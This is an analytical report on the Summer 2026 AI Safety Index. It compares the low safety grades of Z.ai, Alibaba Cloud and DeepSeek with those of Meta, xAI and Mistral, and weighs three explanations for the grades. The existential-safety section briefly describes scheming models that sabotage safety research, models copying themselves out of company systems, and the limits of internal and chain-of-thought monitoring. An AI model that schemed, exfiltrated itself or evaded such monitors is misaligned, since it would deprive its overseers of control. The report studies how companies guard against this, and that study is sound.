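# Why Chinese AI developers get low safety grades, and how they compare with Meta, xAI and Mistral

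## How AI companies are graded on safety, and which ones score lowest

The AI Safety Index grades the largest AI developers on how they handle the risks of the systems they build. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions since November 2024, each with grades from a panel of outside experts. The latest, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies. None of them got better than a C+, and six got a D+ or worse. Three of the six are Chinese (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek), two are American (Meta and xAI) and one is French (Mistral).

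The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades companies with the aim of "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", according to its two-page summary of the Summer 2026 edition. It argues that competition otherwise rewards profit over safety. FLI still listed Summer 2026 as its latest edition at the start of December 2026, so these grades are current.

### Open weights, frameworks, evaluations and system cards

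An AI model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Some companies keep their models closed, which means they hold the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release *open weights*, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter.

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* is a test of whether a model could help cause severe harm. FLI's priority areas for these tests are biological and chemical weapons, offensive cyber operations, AI that improves itself, and signs of deception or unintended goals. A *system card* (or model card) is the document a company publishes with a model to report how it tested the model and what it found.

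Before releasing Muse Spark, Meta tested the model on laboratory knowledge that has both peaceful and hostile uses, and on scientific tasks that it carried out as an agent, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Meta's report. The model did well enough that Meta could not rule out a substantial contribution to a chemical or biological attack if it were released without safeguards, which made it "high risk" under Meta's framework. Meta added safeguards, judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower", and released the model. Meta set the threshold, ran the tests and decided that the result was acceptable. Much of the index grades how well a company carries out these steps and how much of the process outsiders can check.

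### The six low-graded companies

DeepSeek is a startup in Hangzhou. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the hedge fund High-Flyer owns the company and that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models set off a sell-off in American technology shares. The panel judged DeepSeek on V4, which the company released as a preview on 24 April 2026. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and a permissive MIT licence. The programmer Simon Willison thought it was the largest open-weights model up to that point (*DeepSeek V4*, 2026). In its technical report, DeepSeek puts V4 roughly three to six months behind the leading American models.

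Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is a Beijing company that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 under the name Knowledge Atlas. Its flagship model in the index is GLM 5, from February 2026. *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)*, a page in the research organisation Epoch AI's model catalogue, labels Z.ai's release that month as open weights.

Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the e-commerce group Alibaba, makes the Qwen models and releases only some of them openly. Alibaba (2026) announced the open release of one Qwen3.5 model in February, but the top models that preceded Qwen3.7-Max had closed weights from late 2025 on, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Those would include Qwen 3.5 Max, the model on which the panel judged the company.

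Meta was for years the best-known American advocate of open models, but Muse Spark, its flagship in the index, is closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy.

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and makes the chatbot Grok. The panel judged it on Grok 4.1, whose model card dates from November 2025, more than six months before the grading. Mistral, in Paris, is the only European company in the index and had no grade in the previous edition. Its flagship there is Mistral Large 3. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral replied to its grade that its models are open-weight and that FLI's approach penalises open-source efforts.

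Openness, then, does not follow nationality. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral earned their marks with open models, Alibaba Cloud and Meta with closed ones.

Several of these models are no longer their makers' newest. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was already out in April 2026, before the panel met. Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.1 was released in July, and *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered it alongside Grok 4.5 from xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (Willison, 2026) described an August update to DeepSeek V4 Pro, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* covered a new Alibaba flagship with downloadable weights, released the same month. The grades describe the companies as they stood on 3 June 2026, when FLI stopped collecting evidence.

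### How the panel arrives at a grade

For this edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) first chose which companies to grade, using the 11 April 2026 rankings from Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It also considered whether a company was still investing in frontier models, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in advanced research. DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April, in time for the grading.

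The institute's staff then gather evidence on 37 indicators, each a single item such as whether the company has a whistleblowing policy. The indicators fall into six domains:

- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators): which dangerous-capability evaluations the company ran on its flagship model, how hard it tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and whether outsiders tested the model or reviewed the results.
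- **Current harms** (9): scores on safety benchmarks, protection of users' privacy, watermarking of AI output, the record of serious incidents, and military use. FLI added the last two for this edition.
- **Safety frameworks** (4): how the published policy identifies, measures, treats and governs risk, on a scheme from the nonprofit SaferAI.
- **Existential safety** (4): whether the company has a plan, technical controls and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities, and whether it supports outside research on the problem.
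- **Governance and accountability** (4): whether the company's legal structure puts safety above profit, plus three indicators on whistleblowing.
- **Information sharing** (10): disclosure of the instructions and behaviour rules given to models, voluntary commitments, incident reporting and lobbying. One indicator records whether the company answered FLI's own survey, and another whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it is safe.

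Most of the evidence is public: system cards, research papers, policies, interviews with executives, benchmark results and news reports. FLI also emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April 2026, and five of the nine completed it. The staff compile everything into grading sheets. Because some reviewers know little about Chinese regulation, the sheets also summarise the relevant Chinese laws, standards and drafts for each domain. The summaries are meant to keep reviewers from grading Chinese companies only by the American practice of voluntary disclosure.

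Seven volunteer reviewers read the sheets. Six are academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of Montreal and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode. Axios points out that FLI has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that prominent panel members share its worries. The reviewers may well mark harshly as a result. Marking every company harshly would not by itself put Chinese companies below Western ones, but it would widen the gap between companies that engage with catastrophic risk and those that ignore it.

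Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade in each domain that suits the reviewer's expertise. The grading sheets set an absolute standard for each grade, so in principle all nine companies could get an A, or all nine an F. The indicators have no fixed weights, so one reviewer may treat a grave incident as decisive while another looks mostly at benchmarks.

FLI averages the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Each domain therefore counts for one sixth, however many indicators it has. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four in existential safety would count for 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten in information sharing for only 1/60. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed about a given company.

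### The scores

The letters stand for numbers on the American grade-point scale. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F nothing. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus takes 0.3 away, so the scale runs from 0 to 4.3 for an A+. These are the overall results the Future of Life Institute published for Summer 2026:

| Company | Home | Flagship model | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.66 | C+ |
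| OpenAI | US | GPT 5.5 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | GLM 5 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Qwen 3.5 Max | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.1 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 3 | 0.33 | F |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades because FLI evidently rounds down. Anthropic's 2.66 is just below the 2.7 needed for a B-, so it gets a C+. (OpenAI's 2.28 is likewise just below a C+, although one sentence of FLI's text gives it one.) Rounding down matters more at the bottom of the scale, which has no letter between D- at 0.7 and F at 0, so every score below 0.7 becomes an F. xAI missed a D- by 0.05. If FLI rounded to the nearest grade, xAI and DeepSeek would each get a D-, and Mistral would be the only company to fail.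 FLI's headline finding of three failures, one each from the US, China and Europe, therefore depends on how it rounds.

For the same reason, a company can get an F in a domain even if some reviewers graded it higher. Mistral has an F in five domains and a D- in the sixth, and its overall score is 0.33. If all five Fs were zeros, its overall score would be below 0.17, so at least one reviewer must have graded it above an F in a domain where its average was still an F.

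The large gap in the table is the 0.69 points between Google DeepMind and Meta. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 points apart, too little to rank one above the other.

### What the index cannot see

Companies decide what to disclose. The Future of Life Institute concedes that this makes it hard to "distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". A low grade may therefore mean that a company does little about safety, or that it does more than it publishes.

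The grading sheet on biological and chemical risk lists five kinds of test for Claude Opus 4.7, including attempts by nine biologists and two chemists to get dangerous help from the model. For DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3, the entire entry is "Not Mentioned". A reviewer can't tell from that entry whether DeepSeek never ran such a test or ran several and didn't disclose the results.

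Even a published test result may count for little toward a safety grade. Z.ai reported that GLM 5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark of whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. FLI lists Anthropic's CyberGym result among the dangerous-capability evaluations, but notes that Z.ai's score is unrelated to risk assessment. This is defensible, since a company that measures hacking skill to advertise it has not thereby assessed a danger. But it means that the grade depends on what a company says a test was for, as well as on whether it ran one.

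Grades can also be too high. FLI cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official documents are truthful, so a company with polished paperwork may get more credit than its conduct deserves. The index leaves out some important matters, such as how much companies spend on protecting model weights from theft, which they rarely disclose. FLI warns that it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on practices it can document, and that benchmarks and recorded incidents probably understate the harm AI does in use.

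All of this applies to Mistral as much as to DeepSeek, and the overall scores give little reason to treat the Chinese companies as a separate group. The three Chinese companies average 0.74, compared with 0.77 for Meta, xAI and Mistral. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both finished ahead of xAI and Mistral, and FLI calls inadequate safety a global problem rather than a regional one. Yet FLI also tells each of the three Chinese companies, in identical words, that its rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment", a remark it makes about no Western company. Because similar scores can have different causes, the averages don't show whether the Chinese scores need a separate explanation or have the same one as those of Meta, xAI and Mistral.

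## Existential safety, where six companies share an F

In existential safety, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all got an F. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, and Google DeepMind got a D. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) writes in its key findings that no company exceeds a C-, but the highest grade in its own table is a D+. In the previous edition, no company scored above a D. The Independent reported that five of these six companies got an F in that edition, when FLI had not yet graded Mistral.

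People in the field usually call a system that matches human abilities artificial general intelligence (AGI), and one that far exceeds them superintelligence.

### What the four indicators measure

For the *strategy* indicator, FLI checks whether the company has published a concrete plan. The plan should explain how the company will align such systems (make them pursue the goals people intend) and how it would detect a misaligned one before it escaped control. It should also explain when the company would halt development, how it would defend its systems against terrorists and hostile states, and how it would stop insiders from using superintelligence to seize power. FLI also looked for a numerical bound on the risk of losing control, which none of the nine companies has published.

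*Internal monitoring* covers models used inside the company, where a new model usually does its first long stretches of work before public release. The worry is scheming, in which a model appears aligned while pursuing other goals, for instance by sabotaging safety research. FLI gives credit only for specific plans tied to capability thresholds.

For *technical safety research*, FLI counts publications that could help avert large-scale harm. These include work on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them). The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the list of publications up to July 2025. FLI extended it to the end of May 2026 and added DeepSeek, Z.ai, xAI, Alibaba and Mistral.

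*Support for outside researchers* means mentoring, money, and deeper access to models than ordinary customers get.

| Company | Grade | Monitoring of internal use | Safety papers since 2023 | Support for outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | Promises logs of all critical AI development, with AI checking them | 46 | Fellowships, mentors, free model credits |
| OpenAI | D+ | A monitoring model reviews its internal coding agents | 28 | Mentors, $7.5 million for an alignment fund |
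| Google DeepMind | D | Promises safeguards if it judges the risk unacceptable | 40 | Mentors, $5–15 million a year in grants |
| Meta | F | Promises risk reports to authorities | 9 | Early access for outside evaluators |
| Z.ai | F | Nothing public; measures described to FLI | 0 | Open weights |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | None found | 4 | Open weights for some models |
| xAI | F | None found | 0 | None found |
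| DeepSeek | F | None found | 0 | Open weights and training checkpoints |
| Mistral | F | None found | 0 | Open weights |

The table has no column for strategy because FLI found no explicit strategy for controlling AGI at any of the nine companies. Z.ai says it has one but has not published it. FLI says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest only because of their research and support for outsiders. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

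These three companies have also become less willing to promise to pause development. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause if its models outgrew its ability to follow its own safety procedures, but in February 2026 it made pausing depend on what its competitors do. Google DeepMind first wrote that it "would put on hold" further work, then that its response "may involve" doing so, and then made no commitment. A D in this domain therefore reflects a company's research more than its planning.

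### Why six equal grades can't identify a cause

Meta, xAI and Mistral did no better on existential safety than the Chinese companies, so conditions particular to China can't be the only cause of an F.

The six Fs rule out few other explanations. Because F is the lowest grade, the grades would be the same even if Chinese conditions had made Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek do worse than Meta. They would also be the same whether all six companies failed for one shared reason or each failed for its own. Telling these explanations apart would require results that differ among the six companies, and their published grades are identical.

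The six companies' existential safety scores probably differ, since an F covers any average below 0.7 if FLI rounds domain scores down too. FLI doesn't publish the domain scores, but the overall scores put limits on them. Z.ai's overall 0.88 means its six domain scores add up to about 5.3. Z.ai got a C- for current harms, a D for information sharing and a D- for safety frameworks. Those three grades account for between 3.4 and 4.3 of the total, which leaves between 1.0 and 1.9 for its three Fs, or roughly 0.3 to 0.6 each on average. The same calculation gives Mistral's five Fs an average of only 0.2 to 0.3. Reviewers therefore scored Z.ai's Fs higher on average than Mistral's, but two of Z.ai's three are in risk assessment and governance, so the difference may have nothing to do with existential safety.

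### The evidence behind the six Fs

The grading sheets are more useful than the grades because they show how the six companies differ. Meta has the most to show. In April 2026 it added loss of control to the risks in its safety framework, with two scenarios in which critical control mechanisms fail. FLI notes that Meta also lists broader concerns, such as models acquiring resources on their own or copying themselves out of the company's systems, but doesn't commit to testing for them or reducing them. Meta has published nine safety papers, more than twice as many as the other five companies combined.

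The same revision removed Meta's firmest commitments. At the critical threshold, the instruction to stop became "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high threshold, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". Reviewers welcomed Meta's new interest in the subject but still gave it an F, which seems fair because Meta now commits to less, even though it discusses loss of control in more detail.

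xAI has a document too. Its framework of August 2025 covers loss of control, which it proposes to handle by training models to be controllable and by instructing them through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. The company also committed to shut a system down fully until it had a more targeted response. FLI found no sign that xAI had followed this up, and "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". xAI has published no safety papers, offers outside researchers nothing that FLI could identify, and didn't return the survey. It differs from Meta less in what it has promised than in whether anyone seems to be working on it.

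FLI gives Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek identically worded advice to move beyond "passive deference to regulation". It says that relying entirely on government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. The companies also have little guidance to rely on, since by FLI's own account no Chinese law, technical standard or draft rule covers existential safety. A government framework and speeches by leaders say that AI must stay under human control, but they give only a broad direction.

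The criticism fits some of the three companies better than others. Z.ai told FLI that it has an internal strategy for existential risk, and that it assesses models before using them internally, though less stringently than before releasing them. The assessment covers hacking, AI research, scheming and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it). Z.ai also says that it keeps logs of all internal use for at least 30 days, analyses them for abnormal behaviour, and monitors live output so that it can edit or regenerate anything suspicious. Nobody outside the company can check this. If it is true, Z.ai is doing more than its public record suggests, and it received an F partly because it hasn't published this work.

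The paper count may also understate Z.ai's work. FLI lists no papers for the company but elsewhere credits it with "some proactive safety research built into products".

Alibaba Cloud has four papers but no public strategy or monitoring plan, and it didn't answer the survey. DeepSeek has no papers, public strategy or monitoring plan, and didn't answer either. It does release intermediate checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model taken during training, and FLI considers them useful to outside researchers. Open weights also give researchers what FLI calls "de facto deep access" to models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, while Anthropic gives deeper access only to a very limited number of testing partners. The four companies with open weights still received an F.

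Mistral's entries are as empty as DeepSeek's, but FLI criticizes it for a different reason. FLI says Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI, and sometimes dismiss them, when the company should be explaining how it would keep such AI under control.

On this evidence, Meta and Z.ai have the most to show, Alibaba Cloud has a little research, xAI has an ageing document, and DeepSeek and Mistral have almost nothing. The six don't divide by country. I would put little weight on the exact order, since Z.ai's place in it depends on its own survey answers.

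### What company leaders have said about extreme risk

FLI counts leaders' public statements under information sharing, so a chief executive's warnings don't earn credit in existential safety. xAI shows why this separation makes sense, because it has one of the emptiest entries in existential safety even though Elon Musk has given starker warnings than any leader of the other five companies. He called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, told senators in 2023 that there was some chance it would kill everyone, and in 2024 put the chance of AI going bad at 10 to 20%. In 2026 he told the jury in his lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI "could kill us all".

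Mark Zuckerberg worries more about who controls AI than about people losing control of it. In a 2024 interview he said that the prospect of an untrustworthy government or company having very strong AI kept him up at night. He thought the concern about bioweapons made sense, but described deception by AI systems as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks". That year he also argued that open models were safer than closed ones, but by July 2025 he was writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly. FLI sees more emphasis on catastrophic risk at Meta since a 2025 leadership change put Alexandr Wang in charge of its superintelligence work. Before joining Meta, Wang co-wrote a paper warning that superintelligent AI could help rogue actors engineer bioweapons.

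Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has called warnings about extreme risk "distraction tactics" and said that the larger near-term danger is AI's influence on how people think and vote. He thinks some large companies exaggerate existential risk to win regulation that would lock out smaller competitors. He has also said that he doesn't believe in AGI and that talk of it is "about creating God".

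Z.ai's leaders are closer to Musk than to Mensch on existential risk. The chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed FLI's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. FLI reports that Zhang and the chief scientist, Tang Jie, have both acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks. But the company has not slowed down. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, says Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". That is a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Reviewers criticised Anthropic and OpenAI for racing towards this.

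DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. His silence is weak evidence of what he thinks, because Beijing has reportedly told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval. Some of his staff have said more. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, told a state-backed conference that AI would eventually free people from work entirely and that this would profoundly disrupt society. In September 2026, his colleague Liu Shengyu published a personal blog post that went viral. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates part of it. Liu expects AI to match or surpass him at his own specialist programming within a year. He keeps working because he thinks other companies would build the same systems anyway, and wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He cut one passage short because he feared censorship.

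Chen and Liu worry about jobs and who will own the technology. Neither passage is about losing control of it, the risk this domain covers. Alibaba Cloud's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks of any kind.

### The debate in China

Some Chinese companies are silent about these risks, but it is hard to believe now that people in China haven't heard the arguments or don't take them seriously. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a study of more than 60 mainland Chinese media pieces about four Western essays on the safety of advanced AI. The pieces generally summarised the essays credibly and with urgency, though they often avoided sensitive subjects such as competition with the United States or control by the Communist Party. Because the sample includes only articles that discuss Western safety writing, it shows that the arguments reach Chinese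 readers but not how common such interest is.

In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a researcher who trains AI agents said that his team took some of its cues on safety from Western institutions such as METR, an American organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own.

Chinese officials have become more outspoken since FLI stopped collecting evidence in June. In September the minister of state security published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan, quoted by jacquesthibs, considers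 this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

None of this, including the *Qiushi* article, is a call to slow down. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that in September Xi Jinping said in Washington that AI must stay under human control, while his foreign ministry dismissed American proposals for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Donald Trump also opposed a slowdown, so this position is not unique to China.

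jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If that is right, it would explain their thin plans, because they would expect very useful machines and see less need to prepare for uncontrollable ones. They would also resemble Mistral more than xAI, which has done little about the danger even though its founder believes in it.

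### Whether the domain rewards a worldview or a budget

Mensch's position raises an objection to the whole domain. A company that considers superintelligence a fantasy has no reason to write a plan for controlling it, and will fail for not having one. FLI says that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address existential-risk strategy, so a company could satisfy them and still get an F. FLI also concedes that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments.

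This domain does reward companies for sharing the panel's worries, but evidently only if they act on them. Musk has voiced those worries for more than a decade and Z.ai's chief executive signed FLI's own statement, yet xAI and Z.ai both failed. Two reviewers also questioned safety research that is fashionable in San Francisco. One criticised reliance on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". The other was sceptical of monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, because this text may not reveal how the model really reasons.

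Money is a clearer factor, because FLI counts papers without adjusting for a company's size, and grants and fellowships are expensive. A small company such as Mistral can't be expected to match Google DeepMind's 40 papers or its grant fund. But Meta has only nine papers and Alibaba four, though both are among the largest technology companies in the world. The low-graded companies also mostly lack a written strategy or a plan for monitoring internal models, which would cost far less than a research programme.

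FLI keeps the domain because it considers planning for existential risk urgent, and it cites a 2024 paper in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others in support. It also says that the companies it grades are trying to build AGI or superintelligence, and that several expect to succeed within two to five years. In the institute's release, FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, described the companies as "sprinting toward a cliff" despite acknowledging the risks.

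This is a good answer for Meta, xAI and Z.ai, because they say they want these systems and FLI can fairly ask how they would control them. It is a weaker answer for Mistral, whose chief executive says he doesn't believe in AGI. But Mistral's defence depends on his being right, since a powerful model would be no safer if its maker hadn't expected it.

The dispute affects the overall grades less than its subject suggests. Existential safety makes up one sixth of the overall score and accounts for at most 0.28 of the 1.34 points between Anthropic and Meta, so most of that gap comes from other domains. Among the six companies with an F, differences hidden by the shared grade can move an overall score by no more than 0.12, which is enough to reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud but of no other pair.

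## Three explanations of the low Chinese marks

There are three main explanations of why Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek get low safety grades. The *China explanation* is that these companies answer to regulators whose rules don't cover extreme risks, and the Chinese public doesn't expect companies to do more than the rules require. The *shared-profile explanation* is that they do badly for the same reasons as Mistral and other weaker Western companies, which also release open weights, publish little about safety and hurry to catch up with the leaders. The *grading explanation* is that reviewers give credit for kinds of documents that American and British labs invented, and miss what Chinese companies do instead.

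Many of the people who make these arguments want to explain how Chinese developers behave, or to warn Americans about it. They aren't discussing the AI Safety Index, so applying their arguments to its grades takes some inference.

### The China explanation

The crude version is that China doesn't care about AI safety and will never slow down, a common reply in American debates when somebody proposes a safety rule. Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast on AI, calls this reply the "but China" endpoint in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026) and spends two and a half hours arguing against it.

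A better version, which doesn't assume that Chinese engineers are indifferent, appears in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports on the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, writes that Chinese labs generally treat safety as "a compliance obligation rather than an independent research priority". They follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Those rules mostly concern content. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" means security and control of information. He found little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, and almost no attention in the labs to loss of control.

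Chinese companies have good reason to concentrate on what the binding rules require. Breaking them can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and regulators can suspend its service. Companies must register their algorithms, assess security before launch and label AI-generated content. But FLI finds no binding national rule or standard that explicitly covers extreme risks from the most advanced models. A company can therefore obey every rule and still have nothing to report when graders assess its safeguards against biological weapons.

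Officials also have reasons to favour growth. Graylin reports that regional leaders must show results on four measures: jobs, business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. Persuading a local company to publish a system card does not count towards any of them. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the same collection, describes a similar balance in central government. The State Council, China's cabinet, told regulators to address emerging risks with narrow prohibitions and to avoid deterring good-faith innovation.

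Two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, give a more political explanation. In April 2026 they began investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and they released their findings in November, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). In the foreword, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published with the full text, they argue that a company adopting an AI model also takes on the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, and that increasingly "those developers answer to Beijing."

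The chairmen mainly worry about American dependence on Chinese technology. Their reasoning would also explain a low safety grade, because a company that takes its priorities from Beijing will do the safety work Beijing asks for. *Red Lines* (2026), an American national security study published in June, similarly groups at least seven Chinese developers as a "serious and growing threat".

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested others privately. A writer on the forum LessWrong complains in *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* that Chinese companies haven't taken even the "commendable but insufficient" steps of their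 American peers, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release. Neither source shows that the shortfall has a specifically Chinese cause. SemiAnalysis counted no Western companies, and the LessWrong writer compares Chinese companies only with American ones, which leaves out Mistral.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says each Chinese company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". This suggests that the companies owe much of the credit they did get to Chinese law, not that regulation caused their low grades. That reading fits the Winter 2025 edition, which reported that reviewers had commended practices required by Chinese rules, including content labelling and incident reporting. FLI thought these practices gave Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western ones on some indicators.

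Chinese rules can therefore earn a company credit in the areas they cover, but a company that does only what the rules require earns none in other areas. This means regulation doesn't simply lower the grades.

One of the conditions in China may be partly a result of American policy. Several people told Graylin that American restrictions on advanced chips leave Chinese labs with less computing power for testing, and that labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners. The argument is plausible because thorough testing uses chips that labs also need for training and for serving paying customers, though it also suits companies that want the restrictions lifted.

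### The shared-profile explanation

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) writes in its key findings for Summer 2026 that "inadequate safety is a global problem, not a regional one," and points to the failing grades on three continents. When the previous edition came out, Sabina Nong, the FLI researcher who led the collection of evidence, had already grouped the companies without regard to nationality. The American Bazaar reported that she saw "two clusters of companies", with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in front and xAI, Meta and the three Chinese companies on the next tier.

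The top four companies in the Summer 2026 ranking are American and have closed flagship models. In interviews for *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Nong and FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, cautioned against simply attributing the ranking to nationality or openness. xAI is American and closed, while DeepSeek is Chinese and open, yet their scores are close together. Tegmark wondered whether the top three do well "because they're from America, or because they're the richest companies" and have been at it longest. He declined to speculate, though he firmly believes the problem is global.

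Open weights would lower a developer's grade by taking away its control over the model. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) explains that a company with a closed model can restrict its users and change the safeguards when a new danger appears, whereas anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. A promise to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model means little once thousands of people have their own copies. A developer of open models therefore has fewer safeguards to promise, and perhaps less reason to write a policy about them.

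Being behind the leaders creates a different pressure. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 (2026), by the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. A company in that position sells a cheaper substitute for existing models, and it falls further behind the leaders with each month it spends on safety tests. It can also tell itself that the tests matter less because a more capable model is already in use. The same would apply equally to Mistral.

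Belief in open models also plays a part. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who felt he had to join the arms race, also argued in the blog post translated by Zhang that the most advanced AI should reach everyone "in an open and cheap way". He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. People who think the main danger is a few companies controlling AI can see releasing the weights as a safety measure. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case for open models when Meta still released its best ones, so the belief isn't unique to China.

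People who see the problem this way tend to want rules that ignore a model's origin. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, for example, proposes testing every model for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and making access to the American market depend on the results. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, makes a narrower point in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*. She argues that a company worried about its data going to China should care who "owns and operates" the server a model runs on, not who made the model.

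### The grading explanation

Some of the best evidence for the grading explanation comes from the graders. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tells its reviewers that it is "challenging to provide a fair comparison" between Chinese and American companies, because American companies often make voluntary commitments while Chinese companies often prepare for draft laws and government standards that aren't yet in force. FLI says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to abide by the voluntary commitments or by the draft laws and standards. It adds that Chinese companies may make few voluntary commitments partly because of what their regulators expect and how companies in China can take part in making policy.

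If that is right, reviewers may be treating a difference in custom as a difference in safety. Anthropic helped establish the practice of publishing safety frameworks in 2023. A Chinese company can show a regulator much the same care in a confidential filing and get no credit for it from reviewers. This could happen even if no reviewer is prejudiced against China.

The list of indicators gives this explanation some support. Under information sharing, FLI checks whether a company has reported to the G7's Hiroshima process on AI and signed the European Union's code of practice. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU. Another indicator covers testimony, public consultations and coalitions on AI safety laws, and a company in Hangzhou has less occasion for these than one in Washington or Brussels. Chinese companies can still do all of these things.

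The Future of Life Institute tried to correct for the problem by adding summaries of Chinese regulation to the Winter 2025 edition, which it said addressed a limitation of the previous one. But reviewers still decide how much credit compliance deserves. A reviewer who counts only published frameworks can read the summary and give the same F as before.

Foreign observers spent two years asking where China's AI safety institute was. Paul Triolo, Graylin's colleague at the Asia Society, now thinks that question "may have been the wrong one all along". China has been building a network of state-backed laboratories, universities, standards bodies and companies that share the work. One of those bodies, CAICT, has launched its first safety assessments of 2026 and invited Chinese companies to register, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). If much of the testing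 happens there, a reviewer who looks only at a company's own publications may miss it.

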